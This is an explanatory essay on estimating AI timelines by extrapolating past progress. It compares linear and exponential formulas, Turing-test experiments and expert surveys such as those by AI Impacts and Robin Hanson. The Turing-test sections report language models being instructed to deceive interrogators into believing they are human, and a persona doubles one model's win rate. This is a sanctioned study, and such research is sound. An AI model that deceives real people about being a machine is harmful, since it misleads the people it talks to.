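# Estimating how far AI is from human-like behaviour by extrapolating its past progress, and what exponential growth changes

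## The question and the two basic calculations

One of the simplest ways to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will behave like a human uses only the field's own history. A forecaster compares how far AI has come over several decades of research with how far it has left to go, and projects the past pace forward. The wiki entry *Fractional progress argument for AI timelines*, which also calls this the "extrapolation argument", reduces the method to a trend in AI progress and a cutoff at which the forecaster will count AI as human-like. One forecasting project in the entry tracks the rate at which machines take over human work and sets the cutoff at 100%.

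"Human-like behaviour" here means matching human performance on a test or range of tasks that the forecaster chooses beforehand. That level of performance is the end point of the extrapolation. Forecasters using the same record of past progress will get different dates if one chooses a five-minute conversation and another chooses every job in the economy.

Epoch AI, in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolation with reasoning from first principles, which starts from the capabilities and resource use of the human brain, the supply of training data and the cost of giving a machine feedback on a task. Economists often prefer extrapolation. It is appealing partly because it needs no theory of intelligence, but its result depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to past progress. A straight line can put human-like behaviour centuries away where an exponential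 curve puts it within decades.

### Why fifty years

Extrapolations of this kind usually span fifty years, partly because of when anniversaries happen to fall. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in "about fifty years" a computer could often pass for human in a short written conversation. This had not happened by 2000. The paper also contains a small straight-line projection. Turing guessed that such a machine would need a store of about a billion binary digits, and he estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people working steadily for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits, while one person would need some 2,700 years to write a billion. Turing said a faster method seemed desirable and proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

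The other anniversary is that of the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, usually taken as the start of AI as a research field. In 2006, five of the original participants returned for a conference on the past fifty years and the next fifty. They had seen the same progress but drew different conclusions from it. John McCarthy, who had helped organise the workshop, thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would still fall short by then, and Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. One merit of a fifty-year baseline is that it includes both booms and the funding slumps known as AI winters, so the average pace does not depend on one good or bad decade.

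The record is now twenty years longer. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, replaced most rival methods. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, and in the 2020s those models brought fluent conversation with machines into general use. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, shows AI systems becoming more powerful over eight decades as the computation used to train them rose. Dartmouth marked the seventieth anniversary in October 2026 with its *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*, whose organisers had shifted their focus from the abilities of machines to what people must do in their presence.

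### Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves

Straight-line growth adds the same amount in every equal period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and the doubling time is how long it takes to multiply by two. The inventor Ray Kurzweil illustrates the difference in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with a lake owner who sees lily pads on less than 1% of the water and leaves for a few weeks. The pads double every few days. Seven doublings multiply their area by 128, and he returns to a covered lake.

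Larger multiples are easier to count in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so ten doublings are roughly three orders of magnitude. Kurzweil's example is the internet, which had tens of thousands of nodes in the mid-1980s. The number was doubling every year, so one could expect tens of millions a decade later.

Kurzweil's explanation for why people miss this is that a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. A quantity that doubles every seven years grows by about 10% a year. If it starts at 100, it reaches about 110 after one year and 122 after two. With a little measurement noise, those gains of 10 and 12 would look like steady growth, yet over fifty years the quantity grows about 140-fold. A logarithmic scale makes the pattern easier to see. Equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced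 and exponential growth appears as a straight line.

Few things grow exponentially forever. Lily pads, for example, stop spreading when they have covered the lake. Growth with a limit like this follows an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve. It starts out nearly exponential, is steepest at an inflection point, and then levels off at a ceiling. Early on, an S-curve is very hard to tell apart from an exponential, which makes it difficult to fit.

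### The two formulas

Suppose that the field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance from its starting level to the end point, and has taken *t* years over it. The average pace is *f*/*t* per year, and 1 − *f* of the distance remains. Divide the one into the other:

years left on a straight line = *t* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, describes the same calculation in words in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), where HLAI stands for human-level AI. Dividing the years elapsed by the fraction of progress made gives the total time needed, and subtracting the years elapsed gives the time remaining. AI Impacts acknowledges that this relies on the simplistic assumption that progress will continue at the average rate observed so far. If progress has been accelerating and continues to, the estimate is too long.

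For exponential growth one counts doublings. A quantity that now stands at a fraction *f* of its target will stand at *f* × 2ⁿ after *n* doublings, and it reaches the target when that product equals 1. So *n* is log₂(1/*f*), the number of times one has to double 1 to get to 1/*f*. If each doubling takes *d* years:

years left on an exponential = *d* × log₂(1/*f*)

If fifty years of work have brought a field 1% of the way, the straight line gives another 50 × 0.99 / 0.01, or 4,950 years. With exponential growth, progress must double log₂(100), or about 6.64, times, which takes a little over 46 years if each doubling takes seven. The seven-year doubling time is illustrative, not a measurement of anything in AI. The table repeats both calculations for other fractions.

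| Share covered after 50 years | Years left, straight line | Years left, doubling every 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49,950 | 70 |
| 1% | 4,950 | 46.5 |
| 10% | 450 | 23 |
| 50% | 50 | 7 |

The two estimates are sensitive to different errors. If we mistake 1% progress for 10%, the straight-line estimate shrinks by a factor of eleven, while the exponential estimate falls by only 23 years. But the exponential estimate is proportional to the doubling time, so changing that from seven years to fourteen raises the estimate from 46 years to 93.

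In the straight-line formula, *f* is the share of the distance covered since the start, but in the exponential formula it is the present level as a share of the target, counted from zero. If a researcher joined a field when it stood at 50 on a scale of 100, and it now stands at 60, the field has covered 20% of the distance since then, although its level is 60% of the target. In the 1% example, the starting level is so close to zero that the two values agree.

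The exponential estimate is also a straight-line estimate, but made on a logarithmic scale, so the two formulas differ in the scale on which they assume progress is steady. In the example, a quantity that has doubled every seven years for fifty years has gone through about 7.1 doublings and has 6.6 to go, so the field is slightly past halfway when progress is measured in doublings.

Kurzweil recalls a debate that turned on exactly this. A Nobel laureate on the panel thought self-replicating nanoscale machines a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed about the distance: it was a century of work at the current pace. He held, however, that the pace doubles every decade, and so put the date only twenty-five calendar years away. (His arithmetic is a little generous. A pace that doubles smoothly every ten years needs nearly thirty.)

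### What the shorter answer assumes

Nothing so far favours the estimate of 46 years over 4,950. The straight-line formula requires fewer assumptions than the exponential one, which needs a quantity that really grows exponentially, a target on that quantity's own scale, and growth that continues until it reaches the target.

An expert's estimate that a field has come 1% of the way is enough for a linear extrapolation, even if the expert doesn't say what the 1% measures. It isn't enough for an exponential one, because a doubling time has to be calculated from a series of measurements of a specific quantity. The computation used in training is one such quantity, and it has grown enormously, but it is an input to AI systems, and a forecast of human-like behaviour is about their output.

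Even a clean trend can't give a date unless we know which value on it corresponds to human-like behaviour. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes this objection using the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Some form of perplexity can be plotted as a straight line, and extending that line a year or two ahead often works reasonably well. But nobody could have said in advance which perplexity goes with which standard of chess. People had to run the systems to find out. The objection seems right, and it counts against any forecast that projects a convenient measure and then treats some round value of it as human-level. It has less force when the measure is performance on a human task and people's scores supply the target.

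Kurzweil's account of the Human Genome Project shows how much easier it is to extrapolate progress when the target is known. He writes that in 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and doubted that anyone would finish the rest within fifteen years. At a constant pace, the whole genome would have taken ten thousand years. If the total doubled every year, the rest would take a little over thirteen years, and the project did finish on time. The genome has a definite length and the sequencers could count the letters they had read, but AI has no agreed equivalent of these measures.

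The remaining requirement is that growth continue. In the 1% example, the straight line requires progress of 0.02% of the distance each year, which is the field's average so far, while the exponential requires half of the entire distance in the final seven years. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers a rule of thumb for estimating how long a trend will last without knowing anything about its causes. It gives the AI trend an expected remaining life of seven years and a 22% chance of lasting less than two more years. Those figures match a rule in which a trend *a* years old has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *x*) of lasting *x* more years. By that rule, a seven-year-old trend has about a 13% chance of lasting the 46 years in the example, and a fifty-year-old trend has about a 52% chance. A forecaster who knows what is driving the growth should be able to improve on these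 odds.

To get a date from this method, a forecaster first has to fix the end point, because the fraction of the distance covered has no meaning without one. They then have to estimate that fraction, most easily by asking people who have spent decades in the field. Next, they have to ask whether to count years at all, since the money and computation that go into each year have grown so much. If a direct measure of ability looks better, they have to choose one, fit a curve to it and find where the curve meets the end point. They also have to ask how long the growth can last. Finally, they have to run the method on the data of some earlier year and compare its answer with what happened.

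## Fixing the end point: what counts as human-like behaviour

The choice of end point can move a forecast by decades. Possible end points include passing for a person in conversation, doing every task better and more cheaply than people do, and automating every occupation. Language models have arguably reached the first already, yet in 2023 AI researchers estimated that the last was more than ninety years away.

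### Passing for a person in conversation

In Turing's test, which he called the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. The machine's role is to mislead the interrogator, and the person's is to help. Turing predicted that fifty years later, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Guessing gives 50%, so the forecast would come true even if interrogators could still tell the difference fairly often.

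The 70% figure was a prediction. Turing's criterion was whether interrogators would go wrong as often with a machine as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952 (typescript *AMT/B/6* in the Turing Archive), he described a version in which a jury questions a single contestant, and he gave a much later date. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass. He may have changed his mind in two years, but the two dates are also for different achievements.

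From 1991 to 2019, the annual Loebner Prize publicly tested chatbots at the game, in conversations lasting five to twenty-five minutes. The best entrant received a bronze medal. No chatbot won the $25,000 silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in the three-player game, or the $100,000 gold, which also required a robot body. In 2014, the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its mistakes. The organisers also used the 70% figure as a pass mark, although Turing had given it as a prediction.

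Jones and Bergen (2026) provide much better evidence in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released their results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human contestant. The interrogator messaged a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. A machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the interrogator chose it over the person. A win rate of 50% means interrogators did no better than guessing.

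Jones and Bergen tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. One set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, with some background about the game and recent news. The other added a persona: an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison they included GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, without the persona, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that runs on simple hand-written rules. The win rates over 1,023 games were:

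| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If the end point is that people can't tell a model from a human, both models reached it, but they did so in both groups only with the persona. If the end point is the 30% win rate in Turing's forecast, both models reached it in the combined results without any persona. By that standard, Turing's forecast was about twenty-five years early. But ELIZA came within three percentage points of 30% among the Prolific workers, so a program from the 1960s would have fulfilled the forecast if the interrogators had been slightly easier to fool.

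The main complaint about this experiment is its five-minute limit. Temtsin and colleagues ran the game with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, usually after about twelve minutes. They also ran the man-and-woman game that Turing intended as the benchmark, in which interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. They conclude that it is premature to claim AI has passed the test.

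The result is clear for GPT-4-Turbo, but it doesn't show that more time would have exposed the other models. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and was instructed to answer in formal language. Within the study, the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Jones and Bergen also repeated their own test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMA won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

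Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also removed the time limit, and they had the model write its own instructions to address the worry that models pass because of the persona researchers give them. In May 2026, 36 people played in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2. Models learn from far less Finnish text than English, so the researchers registered in advance a prediction that judges would spot the machine. The model passed anyway, with judges right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but they were right in only two of the 23 exchanges where they gave this reason. A sample of 36 could hide a modest advantage for the judges, and the researchers removed one possible clue by having the model match the length of the human's answers.

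Machines seem to have reached this end point, at least for short conversations with people not specially trained to catch them. It is less clear what else this shows. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA by most standards, yet it did no better. Jones and Bergen suggest that the win rate reflects how well a contestant fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which will change as people get used to machines. If judges learn what to look for, the same model could score lower next year. A trend in win rates would then partly reflect changes in the judges, which makes it harder to extrapolate.

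### Every task, or every occupation

AI Impacts has asked researchers about much broader end points. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues for AI research. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider whether this was feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it, and set aside cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

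Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On the averaged curve, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

Grace and colleagues also asked survey respondents about the full automation of labour, which they defined as the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116, which is 93 years from 2023, compared with 24 for HLMI.

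The gap is strange because the two end points are nearly the same. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the difference, but they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The labour question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The gap was more than sixty years in both 2016 and 2022, so it is not explained by one unusual sample.

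The survey has a similar oddity in its forecasts for mathematics. The 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, three years later than the date for doing every task, including mathematics.

The estimated date also depends on how the question is worded. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their answers put the 50% date 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI by certain fixed years, usually ten, twenty and fifty years ahead, which put the 50% date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues give the two groups equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

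A fuller description of the end point may not help. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its standing panel of AI experts three detailed scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, objects that the slowest option already assumes a great deal of progress, which could push every answer towards faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covers slower outcomes. The author also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

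The critic read the scenario as something close to human-level AI, while some respondents thought it described the present. This is a problem for any extrapolation, because people who disagree this much about where the field stands will also disagree about how far it has left to go, even if the end point is described precisely.

The post also describes a problem with interpreting the panel's numbers. The institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. It first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of a vote isn't a probability. Someone sure that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not give that candidate a 55% chance of winning. The institute has since changed the wording.

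### Choosing the end point in advance

The best protection against these confusions is to write down the end point before seeing how machines perform. For a conversational test, that means stating the pass mark, who the judges are, how long they have and what instructions the machine may receive. For a survey, it means stating whether "every job" includes plumbing, and whether the date is for the first machine that can do the work or for the year employers start using it. Jones and Bergen, Temtsin and colleagues, and Segersven and Henttonen all preregistered their studies. They still reached different verdicts, but a reader can trace the disagreement to the models and conditions they chose instead of wondering whether someone changed the standard afterwards.

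Moving the end point after machines get close to it can greatly change the estimate of the time remaining. Suppose a field has covered half the distance in fifty years, starting from near zero. A straight line gives another fifty years. If the forecaster then decides that real human-like behaviour is twice as far away, the field has covered only a quarter of the distance, and the estimate rises to 150 years. An exponential forecast with a doubling time of seven years rises much less, from seven years to fourteen. With either method, a forecaster who moves the end point after every success keeps postponing the predicted date, so nobody can test whether the method works.

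People can still adopt a new test. Jones and Bergen suggest games that last hours, use expert interrogators or pay interrogators for being right, and any of these would be a reasonable new end point. But the forecaster should record the old end point as reached, with its date, and make a separate forecast for the new one.

The opposite error is to choose an end point that machines can reach without the wider ability it was supposed to show. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy made this objection to Turing's test in 1956. They imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible turn of a conversation. The number of possible conversations of a fixed length is enormous but finite, so in principle the machine could pass by looking up each reply, without doing anything we would ordinarily call thinking.

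The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's paper for a 2004 collection, replies that this works only in an imaginary world where a computer could store such a table and search it in a reasonable time. Turing needed his test to work in the real one. Copeland seems right about the table, but the persona in Jones and Bergen's experiment raises a more practical version of the worry. Adding a description of a shy young person who uses slang doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. It was the same model, with the same knowledge and the same ability to reason. Someone who took the win rate as a measure of general ability would have recorded an enormous advance that came from rewriting the instructions. (The test can also err in the other direction. As Copeland points out, a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it gave itself away and failed.)

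HLMI is much harder to reach by accident because it requires success at every task, but this also makes its date depend on whichever task takes longest. A machine could outdo people at almost everything that matters to the economy and still miss HLMI for decades because of one remaining task. So a forecaster who wants to know when AI will transform office work should choose an end point about office work, since HLMI will give too late a date.

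### Whether past progress leads to the end point

Even with a well-chosen end point, the forecaster has to assume that past work lies on a path towards it. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on early machine translation, called taking this for granted the fallacy of the first step. Methods that succeed on simple cases may not work on hard ones at all, so an early success may not be a step towards the end point. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, compared claims of progress based on such successes to a man climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon.

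The comparison is good because the climber does get closer to the moon. He could measure his height every minute and plot a steady trend, but the trend is irrelevant to reaching the moon, which takes a rocket, and skill at climbing doesn't help much in building one. If AI is in this position, the fraction *f* in the straight-line formula has no meaningful value, and a longer record or a larger survey won't change that.

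Dreyfus had good reasons for this argument when he began making it in the 1960s. Each program worked in one narrow area, using rules people had written for that area. ELIZA could keep up a conversation of sorts, but nobody could have extended its rules to make it prove theorems or write software. Each new ability needed a new program, so success in one area was weak evidence about success in another.

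General-purpose models weaken the objection. Developers can now train one model to hold conversations, write code and answer mathematics questions, without writing separate rules for each. In a 2025 Epoch AI essay contrasting extrapolation with first principles, Ege Erdil cites a table of what AI could and could not do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among the abilities people noticed most by 2025. Erdil attributes these abilities to larger scale and better algorithms. On a smaller scale, the model in the Finnish experiment did well in a language and culture where the researchers expected it to struggle. Such unexpected abilities are a reason to take more seriously the claim that current progress leads towards human-like behaviour.

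But most of this spread has been among tasks involving text, images and code. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it would take seventeen years before a machine could wire a new house. So the reply is strong for conversation and much desk work, but much less secure for the automation of every occupation, because success with text is weaker evidence about jobs that require physical work.

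Erdil agrees that present abilities are a poor guide to distant ones, but he expects forecasters who rely on them to be too pessimistic. His first example is an influential 2013 economics paper in which Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do only tasks whose rules a programmer could write out. Deep learning then produced systems that perform many tasks without anyone understanding their internal computations. Another example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of tasks, by share of wages, that language models might affect. He assumes that automating them is profitable in 23% of cases, which leaves about 4.6% of tasks, and applies a modest cost saving to those. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a slightly better version of existing language models, but it leaves out every task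 that AI can't yet do but will be able to do in ten years. He expects most of the gains to come from those tasks.

He instead starts from the difficulty of the task and uses the human brain as proof that a solution exists. He assumes the brain performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, per second. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a human education uses about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs passed that figure around 2023. On most tasks, developers also have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

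Evolution found such an algorithm, and Erdil argues from the laws of thermodynamics that it can't have used more than 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He guesses that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total by early 2025, and assumes that the discovery is equally likely to come at any order of magnitude between that total and 10⁴⁵. From 10³⁰, fifteen orders of magnitude remain. If total computation grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it will cover three of them, so the chance of finding the algorithm is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this because the model might be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks this estimate is low, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation to train and run it.

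The argument is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on what AI can do today, but the probabilities it gives are fragile. The 10⁴⁵ FLOP figure is a ceiling, and the real requirement might be far lower. If 10³⁵ FLOP were certain to be enough, the same method would give 3/5, or 60%, before any discount. There is also no strong reason to treat each order of magnitude as equally likely. Erdil still relies on extrapolation, because he projects the thousandfold growth in computation from past growth and uses the brain only to set the end point. His examples of failed forecasts are all underestimates, and they leave out overestimates such as Turing's fifty-year forecast.

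Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a bad one for tasks that AI can't do at all. Current scores on those tasks are close to zero, so a straight line through them can put success decades or centuries away, however hard the tasks really are. The choice of method therefore depends partly on the end point. A forecaster can extend a trend for a task that models can already partly do, but a forecast of HLMI has to account for tasks that have no trend yet.

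The choice of end point also affects which tasks we should expect AI to master last. Erdil relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find many things hard that people find easy, such as walking and seeing. Evolution has had a very long time to make people efficient at movement and perception but has done much less for scientific reasoning, so he expects science to be relatively exposed to automation. By contrast, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers in their 2023 survey to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

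## The straight-line estimate from experts' judgements of distance covered

The straight-line formula requires an estimate of the fraction of the distance covered. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking experienced researchers for one. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and that summer he went back to a conference on probability methods, his old specialty. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true, and thought 7.9% described something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this impressive for such a hard problem. He guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration.

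### How the survey worked

Hanson put the same question to other people with long experience of a subfield. Each estimated how far the subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. Most also said whether progress had sped up or slowed down. The straight-line formula converts each share into a number of years left.

He wanted people to judge each subfield as researchers had conceived it at the start of the twenty years. Otherwise the results would be biased towards success, because people looking back can easily pick topics that grew because they worked. A 2012 survey about web search, for instance, would have shown spectacular progress in a topic that barely existed in 1992.

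Researchers asked for a date tend to say forty or fifty years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson explains why he trusts his own question about past progress more. When people think about something distant and abstract, they rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, much as someone can be sure that a marriage will be happy in general but unsure about next week. A researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty years remembers the obstacles that nobody has overcome. Hanson adds that past experience is a guide only while the field's problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar.

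This is a good argument for trusting veterans about the past, but a weaker one for trusting the other half of their judgement, which is how far the subfield has left to go. Someone can know why every existing method fails on a problem without knowing how hard the problem will be for a method nobody has tried.

Hanson kept adding answers until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) arranged them by subfield. The last column here gives the straight-line estimate, counted from the year of each answer.

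| Subfield | Expert, year | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | speeding up | over 1,980 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | steady | 380 |
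| Early vision in humans | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slowing | 380 |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | not given | 380 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | speeding up | 380 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | speeding up | 380 |
| Probability methods | Hanson and others, 2012 | 5–10% | steady | 180–380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | steady | 180 |
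| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slowing | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | speeding up | 180 |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | not given | none |
| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz, 2016 | already past human level | not given | none |

Some of these answers don't fit the method well. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand human sight rather than how close machines are to matching it. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, did not give a single percentage. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that deeper question answering still had far to go, and that search engines were already far better than people at recalling relevant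 pages.

### What a small fraction does to the date

At the most common answer, 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance would take 20 / 0.05 = 400 years, leaving 380 to go. An answer of 10% leaves 180 years, and 20% leaves 80. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and maybe a great many centuries.

The smaller the fraction, the more an error in it changes the estimate. If Mitchell had said 4% instead of 5%, her estimate would have risen from 380 years to 480. If she had said 6%, it would have fallen to 313. For Cardie, who said 20%, one percentage point either way moves the date by about five years. In general, the error in years is roughly the error in the fraction multiplied by *t*/*f*².

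No one can judge the state of a research field to within a percentage point, and these experts didn't claim to. Five of them said 5%, three said 10%, and none chose a single figure in between, but the estimates based on those two answers are 200 years apart. Cardie and Kautz judged the same subfield, yet her answer implies human-level language ability in 2093 and his, given three years later, implies 2196.

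Averaging the wrong quantity makes the problem worse. Suppose one expert says 5% and another 20%. The average of their fractions is 12.5%, which leaves 140 years, but the average of their two estimates of the time left is 230 years. A few answers below 1% would add millennia to an average of the estimates. This is a good reason to take the median, the middle value when the estimates are in order.

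### AI Impacts' larger sample

In 2020, AI Impacts extrapolated from Hanson's sample of about fifteen people and got a median date of 2392, which was 372 years away. This date comes from Mitchell's answer, the middle one when the table's fifteen rows are ordered by date, with constraint satisfaction first. If she had said 10%, the median would have been the conference answer, which gives a date more than 130 years earlier if "5–10%" is read as 7.5%.

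AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) put a version of the question to a larger group. It asked machine learning researchers which area they had worked in longest and for how many years. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a share of the distance from that starting point to software with roughly human-level ability at the area's tasks. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their time there.

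The calculation is the same as Hanson's, except that it uses each person's own years in the area instead of a fixed twenty. For someone who had joined five years earlier and reported 20% progress, it gives 25 years in total, of which 20 remained in 2016 and 16 in 2020. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers and left out those that put progress at 100% or more.

| Respondents | Number | Median years left from 2020 | Date |
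|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

The median of 36 years happens to match the median the 2016 respondents gave when asked directly for a date, though other wordings of that question produced later dates.

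AI Impacts turns the dates for subfields into one date for human-level AI by assuming that it arrives at the median date, when half the subfields have reached human level. It acknowledges that this proxy is imperfect, because a few important subfields might be enough for people to call a machine human-level, or the machine might need a subfield that doesn't exist yet. On Hanson's answers, human-level AI arrived decades ago with constraint satisfaction if one subfield is enough, but won't arrive until some time after the year 5990 if every subfield is required. There is no special reason to think the median is the right choice, and it depends on which subfields Hanson's acquaintances happened to work in.

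AI Impacts also tried to avoid the problem by separating people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole from those who named something narrower, such as robotics. The median was 32 years for the broad answers and 44 for the narrow ones. This is the wrong way round, since machine learning as a whole should reach human level no earlier than its parts. AI Impacts puts 69 people in the broad group and 70 in the narrow one, which is more than the 107 it started with, so at least one of those counts must be wrong. The twelve-year difference is small compared with the others in the table, but it suggests that people were not reasoning about their broad field by adding up its parts.

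### Why the surveys differ tenfold

Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that he had only asked people with at least twenty years in their field. Applying the same filter to the 2016 survey raises its median from 36 years to 142, a factor of about four. Hanson's estimate of 372 years is still 2.6 times as long. Experience therefore seems to account for somewhat more than half of the tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale, but this figure is rough because the filtered group has only eight people.

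Experience could affect the estimates because progress has sped up. Imagine a subfield in which nothing happened for fifteen years and which then covered 15% of the distance in five. A veteran of twenty years and a newcomer of five would both correctly report 15%. If each assumed that the average pace of their own career would continue, the veteran would estimate 113 years for the remaining 85% and the newcomer 28, because the veteran spreads the same progress over four times as many years.

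There is decent evidence that something like this happened. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine people who addressed the question saw acceleration, and all four answered in 2014 or later. Kelley, in 2015, dated it to the previous two or three years, while Kautz and Legault, in 2016, dated it to the previous five. Deep learning was spreading through the field in those years, and the computation behind it was growing quickly.

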